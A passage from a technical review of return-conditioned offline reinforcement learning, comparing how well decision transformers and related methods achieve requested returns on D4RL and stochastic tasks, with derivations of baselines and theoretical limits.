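| halfcheetah medium-replay | 30.9 | 28.7 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 28.1 | 17.8 |
| walker2d medium | 30.7 | 16.7 | 18.7 | 38.3 | 40.9 | 6.3 |
| hopper medium | 16.1 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 8.4 |
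| halfcheetah medium | 29.2 | 28.9 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 28.9 | 12.4 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 18.9 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 63.7 | 48.4 | 6.8 |
| hopper medium-expert | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 21.4 | 24.9 | 11.7 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 44.0 | 1.2 |
| **Reported mean** | 21.4 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 32.8 | 9.0 |

(RADT's nine entries actually average 18.4. The difference changes nothing in the ranking.)

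Q-ALIGN DT has the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets, and RADT has the lowest on the other two, both hopper datasets. The decision transformer ranks in the middle. It typically misses the requested return by about a fifth of the gap between a random policy's return and an expert's, which is far from an almost perfect match. It's hard to say how bad this is without knowing how large the error would be for a controller that ignored the request.

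### What a constant controller would score

Yang and Zhang do not report this baseline, but it follows from their error formula and the range of returns they request. Their appendix lists the lowest and highest request for each robot (−20.3 and 3,234.3 for hopper, for example), which are the random and expert returns that set the D4RL scale. The requests therefore span the whole scale on every dataset, whatever returns the recordings contain.

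Suppose a controller earns a score of $c$ at every request. With requests spread evenly from 0 to 100, its squared error averages

$$\frac{1}{100}\int_0^{100}(c-z)^2\,dz = (c-50)^2 + \frac{100^2}{12} .$$

The best choice is $c=50$, and the RMSE is then $100/\sqrt{12} \approx 28.9$. The actual requests come in steps, which changes this by less than a point. (The constant controller in the five-request example had a higher RMSE, 35.4, because two of its five requests were at the extremes.)

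A controller that always earned 50, whatever return was requested, would have an error of 28.9. Averaged over the nine datasets, both critic-driven methods, QT and QCS, have larger errors than that. On halfcheetah medium, four of the six methods (the decision transformer, Decision ConvFormer, QT and QCS) have errors within a point of 28.9.

It would be too quick to conclude that all four ignored the request. The halfcheetah medium recordings come from one half-trained policy, and cloning them earns a score of about 43. A controller trained on them may be unable to earn 80 however well it follows requests, and the error measure counts that as a miss. Suppose it follows every request perfectly up to some highest score $c$ and earns $c$ for anything above that. Its RMSE is then

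$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\int_c^{100}(z-c)^2\,dz} = \sqrt{\frac{(100-c)^3}{300}} .$$

The decision transformer's benchmark score on this dataset is 42.6, for which the formula gives an RMSE of 25.1. A controller that earned 42.6 at every request would have an RMSE of 29.8. The full range, from a controller that matches every request within its reach to one that ignores requests entirely, is therefore less than five points. The next table repeats the calculation for each method. The benchmark scores come from Yang and Zhang, except RADT's, which comes from the paper that introduced it, *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024).

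| Method, on halfcheetah medium | Benchmark score | RMSE if it follows perfectly up to that score | RMSE if it always earns that score | Measured RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT | 42.6 | 25.1 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| DC | 43.0 | 24.8 | 29.7 | 28.9 |
| RADT | 42.8 | 25.0 | 29.8 | 25.2 |
| QT | 51.4 | 19.6 | 28.9 | 28.1 |
| QCS | 59.0 | 15.2 | 30.2 | 28.9 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 65.3 | 11.8 | 32.7 | 12.4 |

The comparison is approximate because the scores and errors come from different training runs, but it still separates the methods much better than the raw errors do. The decision transformer, Decision ConvFormer, QT and QCS are all close to the constant-return end, which agrees with Yang and Zhang's observation that achieved returns on halfcheetah barely moved. RADT is close to the other end. Its error of 25.2 is only slightly lower than the decision transformer's 29.2, but it is about as low as a controller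 with RADT's benchmark score could get.

The calculation also shows that part of Q-ALIGN DT's advantage comes from being able to earn a return of 65, which leaves fewer requests that it cannot meet. Q-ALIGN DT does very well against its own limit of 11.8, and so does RADT against its limit of 25.0.

RADT's error of 50.2 on halfcheetah medium-replay is the strangest number in the comparison. Tanaka and colleagues found the same method almost exact on the same dataset, with an average miss of 1.8 per cent of the range they tested, but they requested only returns that were common in the data. Both results could be right if RADT breaks down when the request is outside the range it learned from. For example, if RADT were perfect up to its benchmark score of 41 and dropped to about 8 for every higher request, its RMSE in Yang and Zhang's test would be about 50. A failed retraining would also explain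 the figure. Deciding between these explanations requires the full curve of achieved against requested return, rather than an average error.

### Why the 2021 and 2026 results differ

The two papers used different measures on different tasks. Chen and colleagues reported correlations, which don't depend on the slope or any constant offset, and judged closeness by looking at the plots. For robots they used only medium-replay data, whereas Yang and Zhang also included the medium data, which is much less varied.

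The range of requests seems to matter at least as much. In a third measurement, Tanaka and colleagues tested the original decision transformer on requests that suited each dataset. They discarded the lowest and highest 5 per cent of recorded returns, spaced seven requests evenly across the rest, and ran 100 episodes per request for each of three seeds. They rescaled every dataset so that the lowest request was 0 and the highest 100.

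They measure the mean absolute error, computing the error for each episode before averaging. With seven requests from 0 to 100, a controller that ignores the request has an average error of at least 28.6. This baseline is close to the one in the 2026 test by coincidence.

| Decision transformer on | Mean absolute error, requests within the data's range | RMSE, requests from random to expert |
|---|---|---|
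| halfcheetah medium-replay | 7.2 | 30.9 |
| hopper medium-replay | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| walker2d medium-replay | 8.1 | 18.7 |
| halfcheetah medium | 36.9 | 29.2 |
| hopper medium | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| walker2d medium | 23.6 | 30.7 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 17.0 | 19.8 |
| hopper medium-expert | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| **Best constant controller** | 28.6 | 28.9 |

The two columns use different units, so their values can't be subtracted from each other, but each column can be compared with its own baseline. On halfcheetah medium-replay, the decision transformer has one of the table's best results in one column but is worse than a constant in the other, even though the method and data are the same. Its benchmark score there is 36.6, and even perfect tracking up to that score would give an RMSE of 29.1 when requests run to 100. The measured RMSE of 30.9 is therefore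 very weak evidence about how well it follows the requests it can meet.

Chen and colleagues' 2021 finding therefore largely holds for the robots they tested, but in a narrower form. When the decision transformer is trained on medium-replay data and asked for returns common in that data, it tracks the request fairly well: the return it achieves differs from the one requested by roughly 7 to 12 per cent of the range on average.

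This result doesn't extend to the medium data. On halfcheetah medium, the decision transformer does worse than a constant even within the data's own range. That range is probably so narrow that a small absolute error covers much of it, which would also explain why RADT scores a poor 36.3 on the same test after doing so well across the full scale. Walker2d medium is a clearer failure. A decision transformer can score 74 on that dataset, so if it tracked the requested return perfectly up to that limit, its RMSE would be about 8. Yang and Zhang measured 30.7.

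Training on varied data doesn't guarantee that a decision transformer will deliver the requested return either. Tanaka and colleagues reported an error of 23.2 on the medium-replay data for ant, a four-legged robot. In their plots of these episodes, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero for every request, so the controller earned much more than the user wanted. The robot had met low requests by the middle of an episode but kept collecting reward at the same pace.

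The Atari results have held up less well. On the same 0-to-100 scale, Tanaka and colleagues found average errors of 20.4 on Pong, 21.8 on Breakout, 42.5 on Seaquest and 184.1 on Qbert. The Qbert error is nearly twice the whole range of requested returns, though it varied widely between seeds, with a standard error of 137. On Pong, where the 2021 match was almost perfect, the decision transformer was only slightly better than a constant. Counting each episode's error separately may explain some of these results, since a game whose returns vary a lot between episodes has a large error even if its average return is right. It is unclear whether this explains most of the error.

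Pei and colleagues tested the effect of coverage more directly by removing the highest-return episodes from the hopper and walker2d medium-replay data before training. They then requested returns across the thinned range and above the new maximum. The decision transformer often missed the requested return where examples had become scarce. The missing episodes are the likely cause, because the robot and the source of the data stayed the same. They report this result only in plots, with no numerical error for the decision transformer.

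### High scores without tracking

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a decision transformer delivers the return it is asked for, because the score comes from one high requested return, or the best result from a few. On a plot of achieved against requested return, the score is a single point near the right-hand edge. A curve could reach that point by following the diagonal, where the achieved return matches the request, or by staying flat, where the model achieves the same return whatever is requested.

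The clearest example is Walker2d medium-expert. In Yang and Zhang's tables, QT has a benchmark score of 112.6, a little above the decision transformer's 108.1, but its tracking error is 63.7, compared with 18.9 for the decision transformer. A controller that earned about 107 whatever return was requested would have the same error as QT, and it would walk like an expert even when asked for a beginner's return.

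Improving at the task can make tracking worse. If a constant controller goes from always earning 50 to always earning 100, its benchmark score doubles, but so does its RMSE, from 28.9 to 57.7. Over the nine datasets, QT and QCS have total benchmark scores of 808.6 and 812.3, far above the decision transformer's 685.4, but they are the two worst trackers. Q-ALIGN DT has both the highest total, 856.9, and the lowest mean error, so a high score can accompany either good or poor tracking.

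Whether a curve is good also depends on what the user wants. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, varied the requested return on the three walker2d datasets, including values above any in the data. The decision transformer's performance held steady at these high requests on all three datasets. RvS, the simpler network without attention, also held steady on two of them, but on medium-replay its returns dropped sharply once the request was too high.

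Nguyen and colleagues called the decision transformer reliable, meaning that it still achieves a good return when the user requests too high a one. They suspected that this was because the network could ignore the return tokens. To check, they combined each return-to-go with its state in a single token, which makes the return harder to ignore. The achieved return then followed the request closely, but it fell quickly when the request went beyond the data, so the original version was better for a user who always requests the maximum.

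## Which requests can be met when outcomes depend on luck?

In D4RL's simulated robot tasks, taking the same action in the same state always has the same result, and this is nearly true of Atari games. In many other environments, such as traffic or a game against an unpredictable opponent, the same action can lead to very different returns. A controller can then fail to achieve the requested return even if it has learned everything its recordings contain. The easiest way to see this is to work out what an ideal learner would do with unlimited data.

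### The ideal controller

Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the recorded policy, meaning how often the recordings contain action $a$ in state $s$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the training loss is lowest when the controller's probabilities match the frequencies in the recordings. For a return-to-go of $z$, the controller looks, in effect, at every recording that passed through state $s$ and went on to earn $z$, and copies the mix of actions it finds there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use Bayes' rule to write this mix as

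$$\pi(a \mid s, z) = P_\beta(a \mid s, z) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(z \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(z \mid s)} .$$

The numerator is how often a return of $z$ followed action $a$ in state $s$, and the denominator is how often it followed state $s$, whatever the action. So the ideal controller starts from how often each action was taken in the recorded data, then gives more weight to actions that were followed by $z$ more often than average.

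The left-hand side is the probability of an action given the return, but a user who wants a return of $z$ needs the probability of the return given the action. The two can differ greatly. Suppose one action led to a return of 100 once in every thousand tries, and no other action ever did. Dividing by $P_\beta(z \mid s)$ cancels out how rare that return was, so on a request for 100 the formula gives the action a probability of 1, although the action will fail 999 times out of 1,000.

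The formula also favours actions that the recorded policy took often, because it includes the factor $\beta(a \mid s)$. The returns that followed an action depend partly on what the recorded policy did next and partly on chance. The controller can copy the later actions, but imitating the actions of lucky episodes does not re-create the luck, as Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*.

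None of this harms tracking in a deterministic environment. In a deterministic one-step task, each action either always produces $z$ or never does, so every action with a non-zero probability under the formula meets the request.

### A safe action and two gambles

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a one-step example with three actions, which the recorded policy chose equally often. The safe action always returns 1. One gamble returns 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average return down to −2.5. The other gamble also has a negative average return and never returns exactly 1.

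| Action | Share of recordings | Chance of a return of 1 | Average return | Probability when the request is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| First gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | −2.5 | 1/3 |
| Second gamble | 1/3 | 0 | negative | 0 |

Half of all recordings have a return of 1, so the formula gives the safe action a probability of $\tfrac13 \times 1 \div \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$ and the first gamble $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 \div \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$. The expected return is

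$$\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17 .$$

When the user asks for a return of 1, the ideal controller loses money on average, even though one available action guarantees that return. More recordings would not help, because those with a return of 1 include every win from the first gamble and none of its losses. In that subset, the gamble looks as safe as the guaranteed action. Other requests are even worse, because every return other than 1 came from a gamble.

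### When lowering the request helps, and when it doesn't

Asking for a lower return sometimes solves the problem. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares an action that always earns 10 with one that has a 1 per cent chance of earning 100. A controller asked for 100 picks the second action and earns 1 on average, while one asked for 10 picks the first and earns exactly 10. The controller fails ordering, since the higher request brings the lower return, but a user who knew about the problem could avoid it by asking for 10.

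Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a case without a workaround. There are two actions, and the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. At a noise level of 0.1, the good action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1. The recorded policy took the good action in only a tenth of the episodes. For a request of 1, the formula gives

$$\pi(\text{good} \mid 1) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5 .$$

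The good action is nine times as likely to return 1, but the recorded policy chose the bad one nine times as often, so the two factors cancel. When asked for 1, the controller therefore chooses each action half the time and averages $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, although always taking the good action would average 0.9. When asked for 0, it chooses the good action about 1 per cent of the time and averages 0.11. Asking for 0.9 doesn't work either, because no single episode returned 0.9 and the formula is undefined there. The controller passes the ordering test, since the higher request produces the higher average, but no request brings its average close to 0.9.

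It still does better than the recordings, which average 0.18. Russo proves that this is general when episodes simply succeed or fail: an ideal controller conditioned on success never does worse than the recorded policy. In a one-step task, the relative improvement is exactly

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the success rate across recorded actions}}{\text{average success rate}}\right)^2 ,$$

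which Russo calls action-influence. Here it is $(0.24/0.18)^2 \approx 1.78$, and the rise from 0.18 to 0.5 is indeed 178 per cent. If the actions hardly differ, neither does the controller. With two equally common actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, conditioning on success raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1 per cent of the gap to always choosing the better action.

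The guarantee does not cover requests for an unusually high return when many returns are possible. If the recordings in the 10-or-100 example used both actions equally, their average return would be 5.5, and requesting 100 would lower the controller's average to 1. Russo shows the same problem in a simulation with 100 actions. One action reliably earns about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. Counting an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold works very well for moderately high thresholds, because only the reliable action consistently exceeds them. When the threshold is too high, the volatile actions exceed it more often, and the controller becomes worse than the recorded policy.

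### Three conditions for meeting a request

How much luck can a controller tolerate? The main theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues gives a limit for episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It assumes three things:

1. **Support.** From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes have exactly the requested return.
2. **Near-determinism.** For each state and action there is one normal reward and one normal next state, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$. The starting state can be random.
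3. **Consistent updating.** The controller subtracts each reward from the return-to-go, as in the usual run-time loop.

The ideal controller's average shortfall is then limited:

$$z - J(z) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2 .$$

In the reweighting formula, the chance of earning the remaining return appears in the numerator at one step and in the denominator at the next. If outcomes don't depend on luck and the controller correctly subtracts each reward from the requested return, these two numbers are equal and cancel throughout the episode. This leaves the recorded probability of the whole action sequence, multiplied by zero if the sequence would not produce the requested return. The controller therefore follows only sequences that produce that return.

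In a nearly deterministic environment, the chance that a surprise breaks this chain somewhere in the episode is at most $\epsilon H$. A surprise lowers the return by at most $H$, the largest possible return.

Support matters because surprises also occurred in the recordings. If one recording in a hundred has the requested return, and surprises are about as common, every example the controller has of earning that return could be due to luck. The ratio $\epsilon/\alpha$ is a rough measure of this risk.

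In the two-action example above, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $H = 1$, so the theorem limits the shortfall to 0.76. The actual shortfall is 0.5. The limit becomes very loose for long episodes. With 1,000 steps and a tenth of the recordings matching the request, guaranteeing a shortfall of no more than 100 would require fewer than one surprise in about 120,000 steps. This limit covers the worst case, and a real controller may do far better.

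With no noise, the shortfall is zero for any request in the support. If the request is also the highest return possible from the starting state, the controller is optimal. But robots have continuous rewards, so hardly any two recordings have exactly the same return. This makes $\alpha$ practically zero, and these results then depend on the network generalising sensibly from nearby returns.

### A deterministic task that needs too many recordings

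Even in an environment without luck, a controller can fail to reach an achievable return when asked for it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task whose first action leads to one of two branches. Each rewarding action earns 1 on the better branch and 0.5 on the worse one, and the reward stops once the controller takes a different action. The policy that produced the recorded data took the rewarding action with probability 0.1 on the better branch and 0.5 on the worse one.

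On the better branch, an episode needs $k$ rewarding actions in a row to earn a return of $k$, and the probability of this is proportional to $0.1^k$. On the worse branch it needs $2k$ in a row, with a probability proportional to $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. The worse branch is therefore 2.5 times as common as the better one among recordings with a return of 1, and almost 100 times as common among those with a return of 5, so requesting a higher return makes the first choice worse.

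This changes only for returns above $H/2$, which the worse branch cannot produce. But the recorded policy achieves such a return in at most one episode in $10^{H/2}$. With 20-step episodes, a single example would take around ten billion recordings.

A request for a return of 5 would still produce 5 here, because the environment is deterministic and the training data includes that return. The controller follows requests well for returns it has seen, but it can't reach the ones the user would most like. A critic avoids this problem because it learns from single steps. It needs a few examples of the rewarding action on the better branch, but no complete good episode.

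A similar shortage appeared when Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained real networks on recordings of random walks to steer a point towards a goal region. In one version, each step inside a ring around the goal carried a penalty of 1, so walks that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than they gained at the goal. Neither the decision transformer nor RvS achieved a positive return in this version. Both performed well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, which gave the recordings a useful spread of returns.

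### Which goals can a controller meet every time?

Paster and colleagues characterise the goals that a controller can reliably meet. Let $I(\tau)$ be any property of an episode $\tau$, such as its return or its final state, and suppose the ideal controller conditions on $I(\tau) = z$. They call the goal $z$ consistently achievable if every episode the controller produces satisfies $I(\tau) = z$, which is a stricter requirement than calibration.

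Their theorem covers any goal that occurs in the recordings. Such a goal is consistently achievable if and only if

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau) = z) .$$

Once you know everything that has happened so far, learning that the episode will meet the goal must give you no further information about what the environment does next. The return fails this test in the gambling task, because after the first gamble, a return of 1 means that the gamble paid off. The action passes, because knowing which gamble someone took doesn't help you predict how it turned out.

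The condition has to use the whole history. An earlier draft of the paper required independence given only the latest state and action, but Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem but report that the simpler version works well in practice.

### ESPER

The theorem suggests replacing each recording's return with a label that luck can't affect. ESPER, a method by Paster and colleagues, does this in three phases.

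**Clustering.** One network assigns each recorded episode to a cluster. A second network uses the cluster to help predict the recorded actions, and a third uses it to help predict the next states. Training rewards the clustering network when its clusters improve the action predictions and penalises it when they improve the state predictions. The clusters should then describe how the recorded policy behaved and leave out the effects of chance. Without the reward, the network could avoid the penalty by putting every episode in one cluster.

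**Averaging.** Another network learns the average return of each cluster.

**Training the controller.** The controller trains in the usual way, except that its input is the average return of the episode's cluster.

In the gambling task, a sensible clustering groups the episodes by action. A winning gamble is then labelled −2.5 instead of the 1 it would get from ordinary hindsight labelling, and only episodes with the safe action are labelled 1. This slightly changes the meaning of a request for 1, from "earn 1 this time" to "behave in a way that earns 1 on average", which is what calibration measures.

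Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method that trains a critic to give cautious estimates. They used three tasks:

- The gambling task, with 100,000 recorded steps from a random policy.
- Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it fails to block in the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time. Half the recordings come from a near-perfect player, and half from one that always plays in the rightmost column and hopes.
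- A shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, which ends with a reward of 1 if the player makes a 128 tile. New tiles appear in random places.

The table gives the best average return for each method. The maximum is 1 in every task.

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or at most 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

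The paper gives conflicting scores for the decision transformer on Connect Four. The results table lists 0.8, but the text gives a score of at most 0.2, which is equivalent to winning 60 per cent of games. The lower figure is probably right, because a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24.

ESPER also followed its requests more closely. It could win or lose at Connect Four almost whenever requested, and changing the request moved its win rate in 2048 between 30 and 80 per cent. Increasing the training data for 2048 from 5 per cent of the recordings to all five million steps brought ESPER's results closer to its requests but made no difference to the decision transformer's. The theory predicts this result if the labels are the problem.

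Paster and colleagues found further support when they trained ESPER on the gambling task with many different settings. The versions whose clusters leaked information about the next state performed worse. On the deterministic D4RL robots, where ESPER should reduce to ordinary return conditioning, its scores were mostly similar to the decision transformer's.

Paster and colleagues name several limits of their method. The clustering may fail if the network that predicts the next state isn't accurate enough, because it then can't detect when information about luck has leaked into the clusters. Training two networks against each other is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The same recordings can be clustered in many ways, so results can vary between training runs. They tested only returns, and an average may make little sense for other goals, such as a target image.

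### Later attempts to separate luck from skill

Opponents are a source of luck too. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that a high recorded return may come from a weak opponent. An earlier method, the Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer, labels actions with the return they would earn against the worst-case opponent, but those labels are accurate only if the game's transitions are deterministic.

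Yang and colleagues criticise ESPER because it doesn't account for random rewards and still reduces each cluster to one number. Two very different behaviours with the same average return receive the same label, so the controller may mix them.

Dichotomy of Control gives the controller a learned code for the future in place of a return. Training requires the code to have zero mutual information with each reward and next state, given the history and the action, so the code can carry information about the controller's actions but not about chance outcomes. A separate network estimates the average return for each code. At run time, the program samples many codes and gives the controller the one with the highest estimate.

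Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate for a code then equals the return the controller achieves when given that code. The proof assumes that the recorded rewards and transitions have the same probabilities as in the real environment, that the networks fit the data perfectly, and that the information constraint holds exactly. Real training can only approximate these conditions.

Given 1,000 recordings of a two-action task like the one Brandfonbrener and colleagues built, ordinary return conditioning chose between the actions at random at every noise level, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average. On FrozenLake, a grid in which the walker sometimes slips sideways, all the methods performed similarly when the recordings were fairly good. With poor recordings, the decision transformer barely improved on behaviour cloning, but Dichotomy of Control still learned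 reasonable policies. These experiments measure how much reward a controller can earn. In theory, a user could also request a particular return by choosing the code with the nearest estimate, but the experiments only tried for the highest return.

More recently, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, dropped the user's request altogether. At every step, their method replaces the return-to-go with the highest one in the recordings from the current state. The return-to-go is no longer updated consistently, but the controller can combine the start of one recording with the end of a better one, which is known as stitching. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any policy with a consistently updated request. On nine D4RL datasets, their best version of RvS reached a total score of 623, against 524 for the best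 of three fixed requests.

The proof assumes a deterministic environment, and the theorem fails without that assumption. In a choice between a sure return of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of 100, the highest recorded return is 100, so this method would take the gamble and earn 1 on average. An ordinary request for 10 would earn 10. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this family of methods can fail in random environments and describe a theoretical fix as an open problem.

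### Why collecting new data doesn't solve the problem

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) prove in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that upside-down reinforcement learning often can't correct its mistakes by gathering its own episodes, even with unlimited data and no fitting error. They analyse commands to reach a given goal in a given number of steps. A return can serve as the goal if the state includes a running total of rewards.

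The controller repeatedly acts on a mixture of commands, relabels the results in hindsight and retrains. The reweighting formula gives each new policy, with the controller's own average behaviour over all commands replacing the recorded policy. Suppose that, with one step left, an optimal controller must always choose one action for the first of two goals and a different action for the second. The policies for the two goals are reweightings of the same average behaviour, and reweighting can rule out an action only if that action never reaches the goal. If chance lets every action reach either goal occasionally, the controller can't converge to the optimum.

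Their example has two goals and two actions, and each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal with probability 0.4. The best controller always takes the matching action and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. After one round of retraining, the controller takes the matching action with probability 0.6, so its success rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52 ,$$

and it stays there. This happens even if the controller starts out optimal, in which case training makes it worse. ("Diverge" in the title means moving away from the optimum, since the policy itself settles down.)

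This is consistent with Russo's proof that conditioning on success never hurts, because the proof's starting point is the controller's behaviour averaged over both commands. On average, the controller takes each action half of the time and reaches any given goal with probability 0.5, and retraining does improve on that. But the optimal controller was already using the command to reach the commanded goal with probability 0.6, and hindsight labelling discards the record of which command it was following.

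In a deterministic environment, the same procedure converges to the optimum. A 2025 follow-up, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, proves that the learned policies and their success rates change continuously as a small amount of randomness enters a deterministic environment, so slight randomness causes only a small loss. In the example, if each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.99, the controller settles at a success rate of 0.980, one percentage point below the best possible rate.

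### What a missed request reveals about the network

In a random environment, a gap between the requested and achieved returns is not evidence that a network has learned badly or that its behaviour doesn't depend on the request. In the gambling task, a network that achieves a return of −0.17 when the requested return is 1 may have learned the recorded frequencies perfectly. In that case, retraining it, enlarging it or giving it more of the same recordings would not change the result.

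Even a nearly flat curve of achieved against requested return can be correct. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. The ideal controller chooses the better action with probability 0.505 when success is requested and 0.495 when failure is requested, so the achieved averages are 0.50005 and 0.49995. An experimenter would see almost no sensitivity and no measurable ordering, and might conclude that the return input had no effect on the network, even though the network was using it exactly as much as the recordings justify.

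To learn something about the network, the experimenter has to compare it with the ideal controller, which in a small task only requires counting the recordings that match the request. In the gambling task, a network that chooses the safe action two-thirds of the time when asked for a return of 1 has fitted the data, while one that chooses it a third of the time is not responding to the request. In larger tasks, nobody can count the matching recordings, so the experimenter can't tell whether a missed request came from luck, a poor fit or a request that the data doesn't cover.

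A deterministic environment rules out one of these explanations. For tasks that end in success or failure, Russo proves that when transitions aren't random, a trained network's success rate differs from the ideal controller's by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is how far the network's loss on successful episodes exceeds the lowest possible value. A network that fits those episodes well therefore succeeds almost as often as the ideal controller. The D4RL robot tasks are deterministic, so luck in the environment can't explain why the decision transformer's returns barely changed on halfcheetah medium.

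## Why would a model ignore the return signal?

Luck doesn't explain a flat curve on the simulated robots, and a lack of variety in the data doesn't always explain one either. The medium-replay recordings for ant contain many different returns, yet Tanaka and colleagues found that a decision transformer trained on them earned roughly the same return whatever return they requested.

Training optimises the network only to predict recorded actions, so it learns to use the return only as far as that improves its predictions. The return may add little because the recent states and actions already contain the same information. The attention mechanism may also pass on too little of the return signal, or the network may use the return as something other than a request.

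### The history may already identify the recorded policy

At each step, the most that the return-to-go can reduce the loss is

$$H(a_t \mid h_t) - H(a_t \mid h_t, \hat R_t) .$$

Here $h_t$ stands for the recent states and actions, and $H$ is the lowest average cross-entropy any predictor could achieve given the inputs after the bar.

Suppose half the episodes in a dataset come from a skilled policy that presses a button with probability 0.8 at every step, and half from a clumsy one that presses it with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the return-to-go always reveals which policy was acting. Knowing the return-to-go lowers the loss to 0.50, the unpredictability that remains in each policy's actions, but past actions also reveal the policy.

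| Past actions visible | Lowest loss without the return | Lowest loss with the return | Reduction from the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The decision transformer's input usually covers 20 steps, including 19 past actions. With that much history, a network that ignored the return would have almost the same loss as one that used it.

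The two networks would behave very differently in use. At the first step, the one that ignored the return would press the button half the time. Its own early actions would then resemble one policy or the other, and it would keep imitating that policy for the rest of the episode, whatever return the user had requested.

In robot tasks, a single state may be enough to make the return redundant, because a robot that is already running fast was probably controlled by a skilled policy. The return adds even less information in the medium datasets, since one policy produced every episode.

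Benchmark scores on halfcheetah fit this explanation. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, behaviour cloning and the decision transformer both score 42.6 on the medium data and 36.6 on medium-replay. On hopper medium-replay, by contrast, cloning scores 18.1 and the decision transformer 82.7. *Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) removed the attention module from a decision transformer for halfcheetah. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so without it the network had to predict each action from the current state alone and could not use the requested return. It scored 39.5 on average, against 39.8 for the full version.

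These scores come from high requests, so they don't prove that the full network ignored the requested return. In the sweep by Tanaka and colleagues, the decision transformer achieved returns that followed the requested ones fairly well on halfcheetah medium-replay. The network didn't need the return signal to reach its highest score, but a smaller request could still lower its score.

Tanaka and colleagues suggest that networks overfit to the most common returns in the data, which would be a related cause of the flat curves. If most recordings have similar returns, few training examples show what to do when a different return is requested.

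Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because a different network learned to use the return from the same recordings. RADT, which gives the returns a separate route to the action, had an average error of 3.5 on ant medium-replay, compared with 23.2 for the decision transformer. Both networks trained with the same kind of action-prediction loss. The ant recordings therefore contained enough information to connect returns with actions, and the decision transformer failed to use it.

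### Low attention to the return tokens

Tanaka and colleagues blame the attention mechanism. A token's attention weights sum to one, so any weight on states and actions is unavailable to the returns. If the returns get very little weight, the features that determine the action will contain little information about the requested return.

They tested this idea on the decision transformer for ant medium-replay. The network predicts each action at the position of the latest state token, so they recorded the attention weights from that token to every other token in the first attention layer and averaged them over episodes. Most of the weight went to state tokens and very little to the returns-to-go.

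Their return-to-go plots for the same controller, averaged over 100 episodes per request, fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero. A controller that earned its requested return at an even pace would also produce a straight line, but it would end at zero. The decision transformer's lines kept falling past zero, whereas RADT's levelled off close to it. The plots are good evidence that the decision transformer's behaviour didn't respond to the falling return-to-go, but they don't identify the cause.

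The attention analysis follows an earlier one by Kim and colleagues, who examined the first layer of a decision transformer trained on hopper medium. They found attention weight spread over the whole 20-step history, with regular dips at the return tokens. Their question, though, was whether attention suits tasks in which the latest state contains nearly everything relevant. Instead of deriving the weights from queries and keys, as is usual, they had the network learn a single table of weights directly. The weights then concentrated on the last few steps, and performance improved greatly. They concluded that the spread-out pattern was an artefact of how the network calculates its weights.

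That conclusion is also a reason to be cautious about the dips. A second reason is that attention outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so a token's influence depends on its value vector as well as its weight. Suppose a new request changes a return token's value vector by 10 units. At a weight of 0.02, this changes the output by 0.2. If another token has a weight of 0.5 but its value vector changes by only 0.1, the output changes by 0.05.

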